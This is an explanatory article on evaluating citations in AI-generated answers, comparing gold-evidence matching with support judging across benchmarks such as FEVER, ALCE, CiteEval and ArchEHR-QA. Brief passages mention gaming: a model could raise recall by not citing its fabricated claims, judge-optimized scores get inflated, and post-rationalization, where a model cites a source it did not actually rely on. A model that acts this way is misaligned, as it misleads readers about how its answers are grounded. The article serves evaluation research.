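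Gold sets are hardest to complete when systems can search the open web. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which systems check real claims against web evidence. The organizers had people rate the results partly because the gold evidence was incomplete, since several web pages often contain enough to decide a claim. Participants rated 278 pieces of evidence from other teams' systems on a scale of 1 to 5. About 36% got a 1 or 2 for how much of the gold evidence they covered, yet 71% got a 4 or 5 for relevance to the claim. The organizers point out that low coverage doesn't make evidence false, because a system may have used other facts, arguments or sources.

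The automatic evidence score had almost no correlation with these ratings (0.005 for coverage and 0.008 for relevance). Incomplete gold evidence can't explain all of this, because the score compared wording and also gave a high mark to evidence that was phrased like the gold evidence but had contradictory numbers. The sample was also small. One low-scoring case still shows the problem clearly. The system's evidence led to the same verdict as the gold evidence through different information, and the rater gave it top marks for everything except coverage.

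ArchEHR-QA should be less prone to missing evidence than these datasets, because its annotators labeled every sentence that a system can cite. The more likely fault is that annotators mark two sentences with the same fact as essential, as in the aneurysm case, so the gold set requires a system to cite both. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Listing the alternatives in advance

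FEVER was an early attempt to address this problem in the labels. Annotators could record several evidence sets for a claim, each a minimal group of sentences sufficient to support or refute it. In the competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a system got credit for a correct verdict if it returned at least one complete set.

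This rule removes the penalty for choosing a different recorded set, but it doesn't discourage extra citations. The second-place team had an evidence precision of 22%, meaning that only 22% of the sentences it returned matched the annotations. The fourth-place team had a precision of 92% but found a complete set less often.

Dasigi and colleagues applied the same idea in QASPER by scoring a system against the annotator it matched best, and they collected more than one set of annotations for 98% of the test questions.

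Alternative sets work well for a short claim but become impractical for a long answer because the number of combinations grows quickly. If an answer needs six facts and each appears in two sentences, there are $2^6 = 64$ minimal sets, and two annotators would record two of them. An answer that cites the first annotator's sentences for three facts and the second annotator's for the other three would have an F1 of 0.5 against either set, though all of its citations are valid.

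Recording the alternatives for each fact avoids this, since six facts need only six short lists. For the dialysis question, the lists would be {1, 3} for the potassium and {2} for the kidneys. Variant R is a recall score that uses such lists. Yuan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks annotate evidence this way and separate quotes that contain a required fact from those that only give context.

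Cho and Lee build such lists automatically. For each fact, they search the rest of the collection for similar facts, using a low similarity threshold so that they miss few copies. A language model then decides which ones are equivalent. This makes large collections manageable, but the quality of the gold sets depends on the model's decisions. Eight researchers checked two other steps, in which the model filters out unsuitable facts and questions, and agreed with 75% of its decisions on facts and 70% on questions.

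Lists for each fact also have a limit that more annotation can't remove, because someone has to decide which facts an answer needs, and a model may give a good answer that relies on others. The score used in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition has the same limit. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the competition replaced its word-matching score with one based on *Ev2R* (2024), in which a language model splits the gold evidence into single facts and compares them with the evidence a system found. This should give credit for the same fact in other words or from another page, but a different argument for the same verdict would still lower recall.

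### String matching and model judges

A cheaper approach is to leave the gold set alone and find the copies automatically. Yuan and colleagues tested two methods. String matching looks for a fact's numbers and quoted phrases in each candidate. A model judge sees one fact and one candidate, and answers whether the candidate is enough to establish the fact. They compared both with the human reviewers' labels for 915 pairs of a quote and a fact, and then used each method's labels to calculate variant C:

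| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, following the protocol | 0.74 | 0.87 | 11.4% |
| String matching | 0.21 | 0.68 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 8.6% |

String matching is inadequate. Only about one in five matches was a real copy, because the same number often appears with a different meaning. The method also could not work for 108 of the 372 facts, because they contain no number or quoted phrase to search for.

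The two judges did much better, but neither came within 0.05 of Claude on both precision and recall, the standard Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. Qwen missed too many copies, including 24 of the 49 in which an image repeats a text or a text repeats an image. InternVL3 found as many copies as Claude but accepted more invalid ones.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that these judges can't replace the annotation, but note that they tested only two small open models and that stronger ones may come closer. This caveat matters because both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models available in late 2026. Claude's labels are also a model's judgments, made with a longer procedure, so the first row of the table shows what a stronger model can do. Even so, for about a quarter of the pairs that Claude had counted as strict support, at least one of the two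 reviewers did not accept the pair.

The wording of the judge's question also matters. When the same two small models judged whether a quote was evidence for the whole reference answer, instead of for one fact, the mean F1 under variant A was 0.334 and 0.488, compared with 0.552 using Claude's labels.

Research on search engines gives further reasons for caution. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tests model judges on a search dataset in Brazilian Portuguese, reports that they are too generous in judging relevance. Their judgments were still usable for comparing systems by how near the top the relevant results appear, but not by precision or recall over the first ten results. Citation scores are like precision and recall in that they count sentences without ranking them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes earlier findings that model judgments rank search systems much as human judgments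 do overall, but agree less well about the best ones. In MMDocRAG, the correction also made the most difference for the best systems.

### Checking the evidence that systems cite

People can also check unmarked evidence after systems cite it. After the FEVER competition, Thorne and colleagues had volunteers from the teams, along with three organizers, review evidence that the systems had returned. The first 1,003 annotations covered 618 claims and added 308 new evidence sets, 280 of them single sentences. The reviewers also found that 87 claims marked as impossible to decide did have evidence. These rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because the organizers favored claims that many systems had got wrong. Reviewing every claim that at least one system got wrong would have taken far more work, since the 618 claims were only about 3% of them.

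Reviewers can start with the unmarked evidence that many systems cite. In MMDocRAG, 30% of the unmarked quotes cited by at least half of the 91 systems were valid evidence, compared with 0.4% of those cited by fewer than a quarter. A weak model can also suggest candidates, even if most of them are wrong. On a second benchmark, Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B search for pages with copies. A reviewer had to check only the 28 pages it accepted that were not in Claude's annotation, and 10 of them contained strict copies that Claude had missed.

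The ArchEHR-QA organizers could do the same with their competition entries, starting with the sentences that most systems cite but the annotators labeled as not relevant. Some of these will be errors the systems share, so a clinician would have to judge each one. The review would also have to continue as new systems appear, because a later model may cite valid evidence that none of the earlier ones found. After each addition to the gold set, the organizers would have to rescore all previous systems.

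## How does matching a gold set differ from judging whether a citation supports its claim?

Gold matching compares a citation with the sentences in the source that annotators marked as evidence for the question. Support judging compares the citation with the claim it is attached to in the answer, so the two methods can give opposite results for the same citation.

### The original definitions

Liu, Zhang and Liang defined citation recall and precision for human judges in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that answer in prose with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Recall is the share of statements about the outside world that their citations fully support. Even "The Pope is Catholic" needs a citation under this definition, because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

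For precision, the judges label each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A partially supporting citation counts only if the statement's citations together support it fully and none of them does so alone. With $T_{fs}$ for the fully supporting citations, $T_{ps}$ for the partial ones that count, and $N$ for all citations in the response,

$$P = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count as supporting citations. On average, the four search engines had a recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%.

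Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated this approach in a benchmark called ALCE, with an entailment model as the judge. Let $\phi(X, s) = 1$ if the model predicts that text $X$ entails statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. A statement has a recall of 1 if $\phi(C_s, s) = 1$, where $C_s$ is all its cited passages joined together. A citation $c$ has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and $c$ is not "irrelevant", which ALCE defines as

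$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_s \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

In words, the citation can't support the statement alone, and the others can do so without it.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gold matching | Cited sentences in the gold set ÷ all cited sentences | Cited sentences in the gold set ÷ gold set |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations that fully support their statement, or help to complete its support ÷ all citations | Fully supported statements ÷ statements about the outside world |
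| ALCE | Citations in fully supported statements that are not "irrelevant" ÷ all citations | Fully supported statements ÷ all statements |

As a result, only gold matching lowers recall when an answer leaves out evidence.

### One answer, two verdicts

In the ERCP case, the sample system's last sentence cites the part of the note that reports the Zosyn treatment. Gold matching rejects this citation, but a support judge would probably label it partial support.

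That label gets no credit under either formula above, because no other citation supports the rest of the claim, that Zosyn could not flush out the sludge and stones. The two methods disagree more clearly if the system writes only that the doctors recommended at least another week of Zosyn. The citation then fully supports the claim under every definition, but gold matching still counts it as wrong.

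Here is one plausible way to score the sample answer by hand. The first sentence, that medication alone might not clear the blockage, lacks full support because the note sentence it cites does not mention medication. The second describes seeing the ducts, placing a stent, and removing stones and sludge. A fairly generous judge would accept its three citations together. The third is only half supported.

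| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold matching, strict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| ALCE, with the same judgments | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

A stricter judge might object that the note reports the removal of stones but not of sludge. The second sentence would then be unsupported too, and all the support-based scores would fall to 0, but the gold-matching scores would not change.

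The opposite disagreement is more dangerous for a reader. Suppose a system gives this answer:

| Claim | Cites | What the cited sentence reports |
|---|---|---|
| The first ERCP found no blockage. | 1 | A blockage of stones and sludge |
| The patient's liver tests then improved. | 5 | Liver tests and bilirubin still rising |
| The stent stayed clear. | 6 | Sludge and stones blocking the stent |
| The doctors left all the stones in place. | 7 | The removal of several stones |

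Every claim contradicts its source, so precision and recall under support judging are both 0. But the answer cites exactly the four essential sentences, so its output-level F1 is 1. In ArchEHR-QA, the contradictions could show up only in a separate score that compares the answer's text with the clinician's.

### When is a citation redundant?

ALCE does not require a minimal set of citations, so two passages that each support the whole statement both count. Gao and colleagues point out that people often cite several sources to add credibility, and that readers may welcome this for medical advice. But if a citation supports only part of a statement and another citation covers the same part, ALCE counts the first as irrelevant, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is a false penalty.

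This could happen to the second sentence of the sample ERCP answer, which cites note sentences 1, 7 and 8. Sentence 1 reports that doctors placed the stent. Sentence 7 reports its removal, which implies the placement, so 7 and 8 might be enough without 1. ALCE would then reject the citation that describes the stent most directly. This is why ALCE's precision is lower than Liu and colleagues' in the table of scores above.

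*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) notes that ALCE's rule can reject two citations that give the same information. Suppose a statement combines facts A and B, two sources support A, and a third supports B. ALCE rejects both sources for A because each is unnecessary when the other is present, even though removing both would leave A unsupported. Under the paper's looser rule, a citation counts if it supports the statement by itself or if adding it to some other citations gives them the support they lacked.

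*ALiiCE* (2024) gives a different example, in which a sentence has two claims and two citations. One source supports both claims, and the other supports only the second. ALCE treats the other source as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation for the second claim. *ALiiCE* instead splits the sentence into separate claims based on the positions of the citation markers, then judges each claim with its own citations.

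The table shows the precision each rule gives to a statement made up of facts A and B. It assumes a perfect judge and, for *ALiiCE*, a marker directly after the fact it is meant to support. In the last row, [1] follows A and [2] follows B.

| What the sources support | ALCE | Liu and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | *ALiiCE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] A; [2] B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| [1] A; [2] A; [3] B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
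| [1] A and B; [2] B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Using human judges instead of the entailment model would therefore not fix the *ALiiCE* example, because Liu and colleagues' rule also excludes a citation that supports only part of a statement when another citation supports all of it.

These choices can change scores considerably. When GPT-3.5 answered ELI5 questions, its precision was 24.9 under ALCE's rule and 47.2 under Qian and colleagues' rule. But on a third dataset, WebGLM-QA, their six fine-tuned models scored four to eight points lower under their rule than under ALCE's. A rule that only adds ways for a citation to count should not lower scores, so the two calculations probably differ in some other way. In *ALiiCE*, GPT-4's precision on ASQA answers with mid-sentence citations was 66.1 under ALCE and 75.7 when the claims were separated. Its recall fell from 76.0 to 69.3 because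 a source cited elsewhere in the sentence could no longer help support a claim.

### Different averages under the same names

*WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang et al., 2024) combines the two methods. Its dataset has about 7,000 Chinese summaries of web search results, with citations that people added or checked. To score a new summary, an automatic judge splits each sentence into smaller claims and lists every document that supports at least one of them. Citation precision and recall are then calculated from the overlap between the sentence's citations and this list. The formulas are the same as in gold matching, but the judge creates a new reference set for each sentence the model wrote.

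This method gives credit for partial support, so citing the Zosyn sentence would probably count as correct. Liu and colleagues also pool all the citations in a response, while Deng and colleagues calculate precision for each sentence and take the mean. Suppose a two-sentence answer draws on five documents. The first sentence cites four of them, but only one supports it. The second sentence cites one document that fully supports it and leaves out two others that would support it just as well.

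| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Deng and colleagues | (1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.63 | (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67 |

The papers differ in how they calculate recall, and even more in what they mean by it. Liu and colleagues define it as the share of statements with enough support. Deng and colleagues define it as the share of supporting documents that the sentence cites, so a sentence with one sufficient citation loses points if it omits other documents that contain the same fact. They also report ALCE's version of recall, which they call AIS (attributable to identified sources). GPT-4's summaries scored 75.7 on AIS and 71.4 on citation recall.

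Researchers also disagree about which statements should count toward recall. ALCE includes every sentence. Deng and colleagues leave out an uncited sentence if the cited sentences in the summary already entail it, which suits introductions and conclusions. Qian and colleagues leave out an uncited statement if the retrieved passages do not support it. They meant to exclude transitions such as "Next, I will answer the question", but the rule also excludes uncited fabricated claims, so a model could raise its recall by not citing anything for the claims it fabricates.

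### Do support judgments agree with people?

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's entailment model with human judges, who answered much the same questions about support. Agreement was substantial for recall (kappa 0.70) and moderate for precision (0.53). When the model flagged a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66% of the time. Gao and colleagues attribute the mistaken flags to the model's inability to recognize partial support.

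Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked in *CiteEval* whether support is the right thing to measure. A judge who sees only the cited text can't tell whether the model had a better source available. In their example, an answer about inertia cites a science-fiction film script, which supports the claim but is a worse source than a physics book. Conversely, a source that only partly supports the claim may be the best one available, and citing it is more useful to the reader than citing nothing.

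For their human annotation, they gave annotators the question, all ten retrieved passages and the answer. The work had three steps:

1. Decide where each statement came from: the passages, the user's question, earlier parts of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. Only statements from the passages, 87% of the total, went on to the next step.
2. Edit the citations. Annotators could delete a citation as misleading, substandard or redundant, or add one to supply missing evidence, refine the support or improve credibility.
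3. Rate the statement's original citations from 1 to 5.

Three people annotated each answer independently. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The edited citations are in effect a gold set for that answer, so this procedure combines some strengths of both methods, but it takes considerable human effort.

Xu and colleagues then compared automatic scores with the human ratings on 1,000 answers from four models. The table gives the Pearson correlations. LQAC is a similar support-based method that gives credit for partial support. CiteEval-Auto, the paper's own metric, has a model perform the same three steps as the annotators.

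| Metric | Judge | Single statements | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall | T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| ALCE precision | T5, 11 billion parameters | – | 0.17 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| LQAC precision | GPT-4o | – | −0.04 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

ALCE's low correlations are consistent with its earlier agreement with people, because Gao and colleagues' judges said whether the text supported the claim, while Xu and colleagues' annotators also considered redundancy, credibility and better alternatives. CiteEval-Auto has an advantage in this comparison because it follows the annotators' guidelines, and part of it uses weights fitted to a separate set of their ratings. The stronger judge model probably also explains some of the difference, since recall did much better with GPT-4o than with T5.

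In the fitted weights, a citation that an annotator had to add lowered the rating more than one they had to delete. F1 weights these two errors equally, which suggests that it may undervalue recall when people can see the sources that the model missed. The comparison did not include gold matching, so it doesn't show whether gold matching would agree with these ratings better or worse than support judging.

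### Closer to the gold span, further from the claim

FullCite provides a rare comparison of gold matching with another measure on the same citations. Yeginbergen and colleagues calculated snippet F1 against the gold evidence and, separately, the similarity between each claim and the snippet it cited. They report a trade-off, in which better matching to the gold spans came with lower similarity. These are the changes when they replaced prompting alone with snippets matched to the source afterwards, in points:

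| Model | Dataset | Snippet F1 | Similarity to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ASQA | +49.1 | −4.4 |
| | BioASQ | +18.1 | −8.1 |
| | ExpertQA | +22.9 | −7.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | ASQA | +29.4 | +9.9 |
| | BioASQ | −7.9 | +2.5 |
| | ExpertQA | +14.1 | −0.1 |

The trade-off is clear for Qwen but not for Gemma. On ASQA, Gemma improved on both measures, and on ExpertQA its similarity hardly changed.

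Similarity is also a poor substitute for support. A small embedding model calculates it from how close two texts are in meaning, so "the stent stayed clear" and "the stent was blocked" could score highly. Yeginbergen and colleagues caution that the answering model writes the claim and the citation together, which may make them similar whether or not the source supports the claim. When they had GPT-5.4 judge support directly, it gave the highest average rating to the snippets matched afterwards. The drop in similarity is therefore weak evidence that better gold matching reduces support.

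### Cost, reuse and omissions

| | Gold matching | Support judging by people | Support judging by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Marking the evidence once | Judging every new answer | Running the judge on every new answer |
| New system, same questions | Reuses the gold set | Needs new judgments | Needs only another run |
| New questions or sources | Needs new annotation | Needs no gold set | Needs no gold set |
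| Depends on a judge model | No | No | Yes |
| Detects omitted evidence | Yes, if annotators marked it | No | No |
| Detects a citation under the wrong claim | Only with gold links for that answer | Yes | Usually |

Gold annotation takes more work at first, but the same labels can be reused to score each new system. The 100 test notes in ArchEHR-QA's 2025 competition have about 2,600 sentences, and Soni and Demner-Fushman describe three rounds of labeling and review, which makes about 7,800 decisions. Judging one system by hand would take about 470 decisions for its answer sentences, plus 330 to 1,280 for its citations, depending on how many it cites. By this rough count, gold annotation requires fewer total decisions once there are five to ten systems to score, and teams submitted 75. The comparison ignores how long each decision takes and the paragraphs that the annotators read and then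 cut from the notes.

A model judge costs less than having people annotate evidence or judge citations, but the score then depends on the judge, and optimizing for that score can inflate it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as measured by an entailment model. On ASQA, this raised recall from 75.3 to 83.9 when measured by the same model, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 when judged by people. Nearly half of the apparent gain therefore came from selecting answers that the model overrated. Gold matching avoids this problem because it doesn't use a judge model, though a system can still exploit it by citing more sentences.

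The clearest weakness of judging support is that it does not detect omissions. In another test, Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited the passage they came from. Citation precision and recall were both 98.7, far above ChatGPT's scores, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE measures correctness separately, and its citation scores should always be reported with the correctness score.

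The same shortcut would fail under gold matching. Suppose an answer to the ERCP question states only that the doctors placed a stent to drain a blockage, and cites note sentence 1. The citation fully supports the claim, but the answer's gold recall is 1/4 because it leaves out the second ERCP, the blocked stent and the removal of the stones.

### When to report both

Reporting both is worthwhile when a model writes its own answers to questions that already have a gold set, as in ArchEHR-QA's 2025 competition. The gold set shows whether the answer uses the important evidence, and a support judge checks whether each claim follows from its citations. The results are most useful for each citation individually, because the four possible combinations point to different problems:

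| | Supports its claim | Does not support its claim |
|---|---|---|
| **In the gold set** | The citation is relevant and correct. | The model found important evidence but attached it to the wrong claim or misreported it. |
| **Not in the gold set** | The claim may be beside the point, or the annotators may have missed valid evidence. | The citation is probably just wrong. |

An evaluator can send the citations in the lower left cell to a person, who decides whether the gold set needs correcting. Two separate averages wouldn't identify these citations. A precision of 0.7 under both methods could mean that the same 30% of citations failed both tests, or that 30% failed one test and a different 30% failed the other.

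Some tasks need only one of the two scores. A system that returns only a list of evidence makes no claims to judge. In ArchEHR-QA's Subtask 4, every system receives the clinician's answer, and the gold links already record which note sentences support each claim, so a separate judge would mainly check the annotation. When models answer new questions from the open web, there is usually no gold set, so the practical choice is to judge support and separately measure whether the answer covers what the question requires.

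## Do systems with higher citation scores give answers that people rate better?

On ArchEHR-QA, systems with higher citation scores tend to give answers that people rate better, but the link is moderate and depends on what people are asked to rate. In *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman compared automatic scores with medical students' ratings for 28 systems that had each answered the same 100 patient questions. Twenty-four were entries in the 2025 competition and four were baselines from the dataset paper. Three students rated each of the 2,800 answers on three questions, giving 25,200 ratings. A physician reviewed the first five answers that each student rated, correcting obvious mistakes but leaving differences of opinion alone.

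The table shows how often the students gave each rating, with its points in brackets:

| Question | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer address the patient's question? | Yes, 45.5% (2) | Partially, 31.4% (1) | No, 23.1% (0) |
| Does it use evidence from the note? | Yes, 82.6% (1) | No, 10.0% (0) | Contradicts it, 7.3% (−1) |
| Does it use general medical knowledge? | Yes, 27.3% (1) | No, 68.9% (0) | Conflicts with it, 3.8% (−1) |

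Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the systems by adding up these points, a method called Pyramid. They made a second ranking with MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely label for each answer. They then checked how well each automatic score reproduced the human rankings.

### Kendall's tau

Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time. If $n_a$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $n_d$ the number they put in opposite orders, then for $n$ systems without ties

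$$\tau = \frac{n_a - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings have a tau close to 0. Suppose citation F1 ranks four systems A, B, C, D, and people rank them B, A, D, C. The rankings disagree on two of the six pairs (A and B, C and D) and agree on the other four, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

The 28 systems form 378 pairs. If two rankings of these systems were unrelated, Kendall's tau would fall between about −0.26 and 0.26 in 95% of cases, so values in that range are weak evidence of a link.

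### Does the answer use the note?

For this rating, Soni and Demner-Fushman report the following results. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties:

| Automatic score | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SARI, against essential note sentences | 0.55 to 0.66 | 78–83% |
| BLEU, against essential note sentences | 0.31 to 0.44 | 66–72% |
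| ROUGE-L, against essential note sentences | 0.26 to 0.38 | 63–69% |
| Citation F1 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 67–70% |
| Citation recall | 0.32 to 0.39 | 66–70% |
| Citation precision | 0.11 to 0.16 | 56–58% |

SARI, BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference text. Here the reference is the essential note sentences plus the patient's question, so these scores depend on the gold set, as the citation scores do.

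Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that text overlap matches this rating better than citation F1 does. SARI clearly does, but BLEU and ROUGE-L did about as well as citation F1. Citation precision did little better than chance.

### Does the answer address the question?

The best predictor of this rating was BERTScore, which compares two texts by meaning. When the reference was the clinician's answer, its tau was 0.56 with the Pyramid ranking and 0.52 with MACE. The abstract says the automatic rankings "closely matched" the human ones, which is generous, since a tau of 0.56 means more than a fifth of the pairs are in the wrong order.

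The paper's discussion of this rating leaves out the citation scores, but its supplement lists every system's automatic scores, which allows an indirect check. The table shows how closely strict citation scores agree with BERTScore across the 28 systems, next to their agreement with the ratings of evidence use:

| Citation score | Tau with BERTScore (calculated) | Tau with ratings of evidence use |
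|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Recall | −0.16 | 0.32 to 0.39 |

Systems with high citation precision tended to write answers more like the clinician's, but systems with high recall did not. The 75-word limit may explain this, because an answer that restates many note sentences has less room for a direct reply. This would fit the study's findings that answers with poor scores for addressing the question mostly rephrased evidence without replying to the patient, and that SARI against the note correlated negatively with those scores (tau of about −0.4).

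BERTScore is only a rough substitute for the students' judgments, so these figures don't show how citation F1 correlates with those judgments. But they suggest that a system chosen for its citation F1 may be no better than others at answering the question.

### Why the link with evidence use is only moderate

Soni and Demner-Fushman think the likely explanation is that nearly all the systems select evidence in a separate step before producing the final answer. Citation F1 would then mainly measure how well a system selects evidence, not how well its answer uses that evidence. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. One test would be to compare these systems with ones that write the answer and its citations together.

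The wording of the rating question could also explain much of the gap. An answer gets a "yes" if the note supports at least one of its assertions, even if that assertion is unimportant, the other assertions lack support, or the citations point to the wrong sentences. If an answer correctly reports a note sentence that the annotators marked as not relevant, its citation precision falls, but the rater can still give it full marks. This may be why precision was so weakly related to the ratings.

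A case from the study shows where citation scores and ratings agree and where they don't. An 88-year-old woman received antibiotics in hospital after a head injury, and her child asks whether they were necessary. The two essential note sentences are 5, which reports low oxygen and an X-ray showing pneumonia, and 6, which reports that she improved on antibiotics. These are three of the systems' answers:

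| Answer | Cites | Strict F1 (calculated) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no information about whether the antibiotics were necessary. | 1 | 0 | Worst at addressing the question |
| The antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the head injury. | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.33 | Worst on evidence and general knowledge |
| She had pneumonia and improved after the antibiotics. | 5, 6 | 1.00 | Best on all three questions |

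The best answer has the highest citation F1. But the answer rated worst for its use of evidence has a higher F1 than the one that claims there is no information, because one of its four citations happens to be essential.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The students often disagreed about whether an answer used the evidence. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.222. Two students gave an answer the same label 76.5% of the time, but because most labels were "yes", chance alone would produce about 70% agreement. Soni and Demner-Fushman point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is so common, and that medical students may judge answers differently from practicing clinicians.

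Low agreement matters less for ranking systems than for judging single answers. Each system's rank is based on 300 ratings per question, so random errors largely cancel out. The remaining errors would tend to lower tau for every automatic score, so the true correlation between citation F1 and the ratings may be somewhat stronger than 0.39. But these errors can't easily explain the better result for SARI, which was compared with the same ratings.

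The systems' macro-averaged strict citation F1 ranged from 20.2 to 62.3. A moderate correlation over such a wide range is little help in judging which of two leading systems is better when their scores differ by a point or two.

It says even less about single answers. Here is an invented example with two systems and two answers each:

| | Citation F1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| System A, question 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
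| System A, question 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| System B, question 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| System B, question 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

System A has the higher average on both measures, so the two rankings of systems agree. Yet within each system, the answer with the higher citation F1 has the lower rating. A hospital that used citation F1 to decide which answers to show patients would choose the lower-rated answer from each system. Soni and Demner-Fushman found that automatic scores matched human judgments better for whole systems than for single answers, and they advise against replacing human evaluation where safety is critical.

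### A second human comparison

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) also report both gold-matching scores and human judgments in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add or check citations after a draft. Two library experts evaluated 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. They judged that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the answers from methods that add or check citations after a draft, and in 69% of the answers from methods that cite while writing.

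Average citation F1, calculated from the published results, is also higher for adding citations after writing (0.32) than for citing while writing (0.28). But the lead depends on a single score of 0.88, for plain prompting on the ALCE benchmark, and without it both averages are 0.28. The human results are published only as one average for each approach, and they measure support for claims, not how well the answers address the questions. The study therefore can't show whether methods with higher citation scores give better answers.

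### Right evidence, wrong answer

Averages over systems also hide cases in which only the citations or only the answer is good. In the ArchEHR-QA supplement, one system ranks seventh of 28 on strict citation F1 but last on similarity to the clinicians' answers. By most measures its text is much closer to the essential note sentences than any other system's, so it probably copied them instead of writing a reply. Another ranks 23rd on citation F1 but fifth on similarity to the clinicians' answers.

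*Cite Pretrain* also found that more accurate answers don't always come with more reliable citations when models cite documents from memory. GPT-4.1 answered much more accurately than the small models that Huang and colleagues trained, but its citations were less reliable than those of the models they had taught to link facts to document titles.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CiteControl, a benchmark built to separate errors in answers from errors in citations. In the paper's example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that answers "1960" has a response failure, because no citation could support that date. A model that gives the right date but doesn't cite both documents has a citation failure.

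CiteControl combines four datasets with short, checkable answers and known evidence. Each question comes with about 20 documents. The main score is citation recall, measured only on questions the model answered correctly. It counts a limited number of citations per question, so a model can't raise its score by citing everything.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. The table shows five of them on BoolQ-M, which has yes-or-no questions that need one document, and on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others and the published overall recall:

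| Model | BoolQ-M: citation recall | BoolQ-M: correct answers | MuSiQue: correct answers | MuSiQue: recall when correct | MuSiQue: recall when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 90.6 | 68.6 | 87.0 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.9 | 90.0 | 63.8 | 74.2 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 90.0 | 54.4 | 76.1 | 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 78.4 | 29.6 | 49.1 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.5 | 70.8 | 24.7 | 46.0 | 37 |

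On BoolQ-M, citation recall hardly distinguishes these models. Llama-3.2-3B cited the right document almost as often as GPT-5.2, but got 29% of the answers wrong, compared with 9% for GPT-5.2. Some of those errors may be faults in the reference answers, but such faults can't explain the gap, because both models answered the same questions. When the evidence is easy to find, a nearly perfect citation score is a poor measure of whether the model understood it.

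On MuSiQue, GPT-5.2 left out 13% of the required evidence even when its answer was correct, and still cited about 65% of it when its answer was wrong. Models often cited too few documents on these questions. They were better at citing the document that contained the answer than the earlier ones in the chain of reasoning, such as the one that identifies Kinshasa as the capital.

Across all models and datasets, answer quality and recall on correctly answered questions had a correlation of 0.745. This is partly because some datasets are easier than others in both respects, as the table shows, so quality and recall could still often be mismatched on individual questions.

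The same separation would be harder for long answers because they can be partly right. An evaluator could still use ratings like those in the ArchEHR-QA study to report citation recall separately for answers that address the question fully, partially or not at all. A system that finds the right evidence but answers badly needs better writing or reasoning, while one that answers well but cites too little needs better citation. A single average would not show which problem a system has.

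## Does a correct citation show that the model relied on the source?

A correct citation does not show that the model relied on the source, because a model can generate an answer from its training and then attach a source that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (posted in 2024, published at a conference in 2025). In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search has found.

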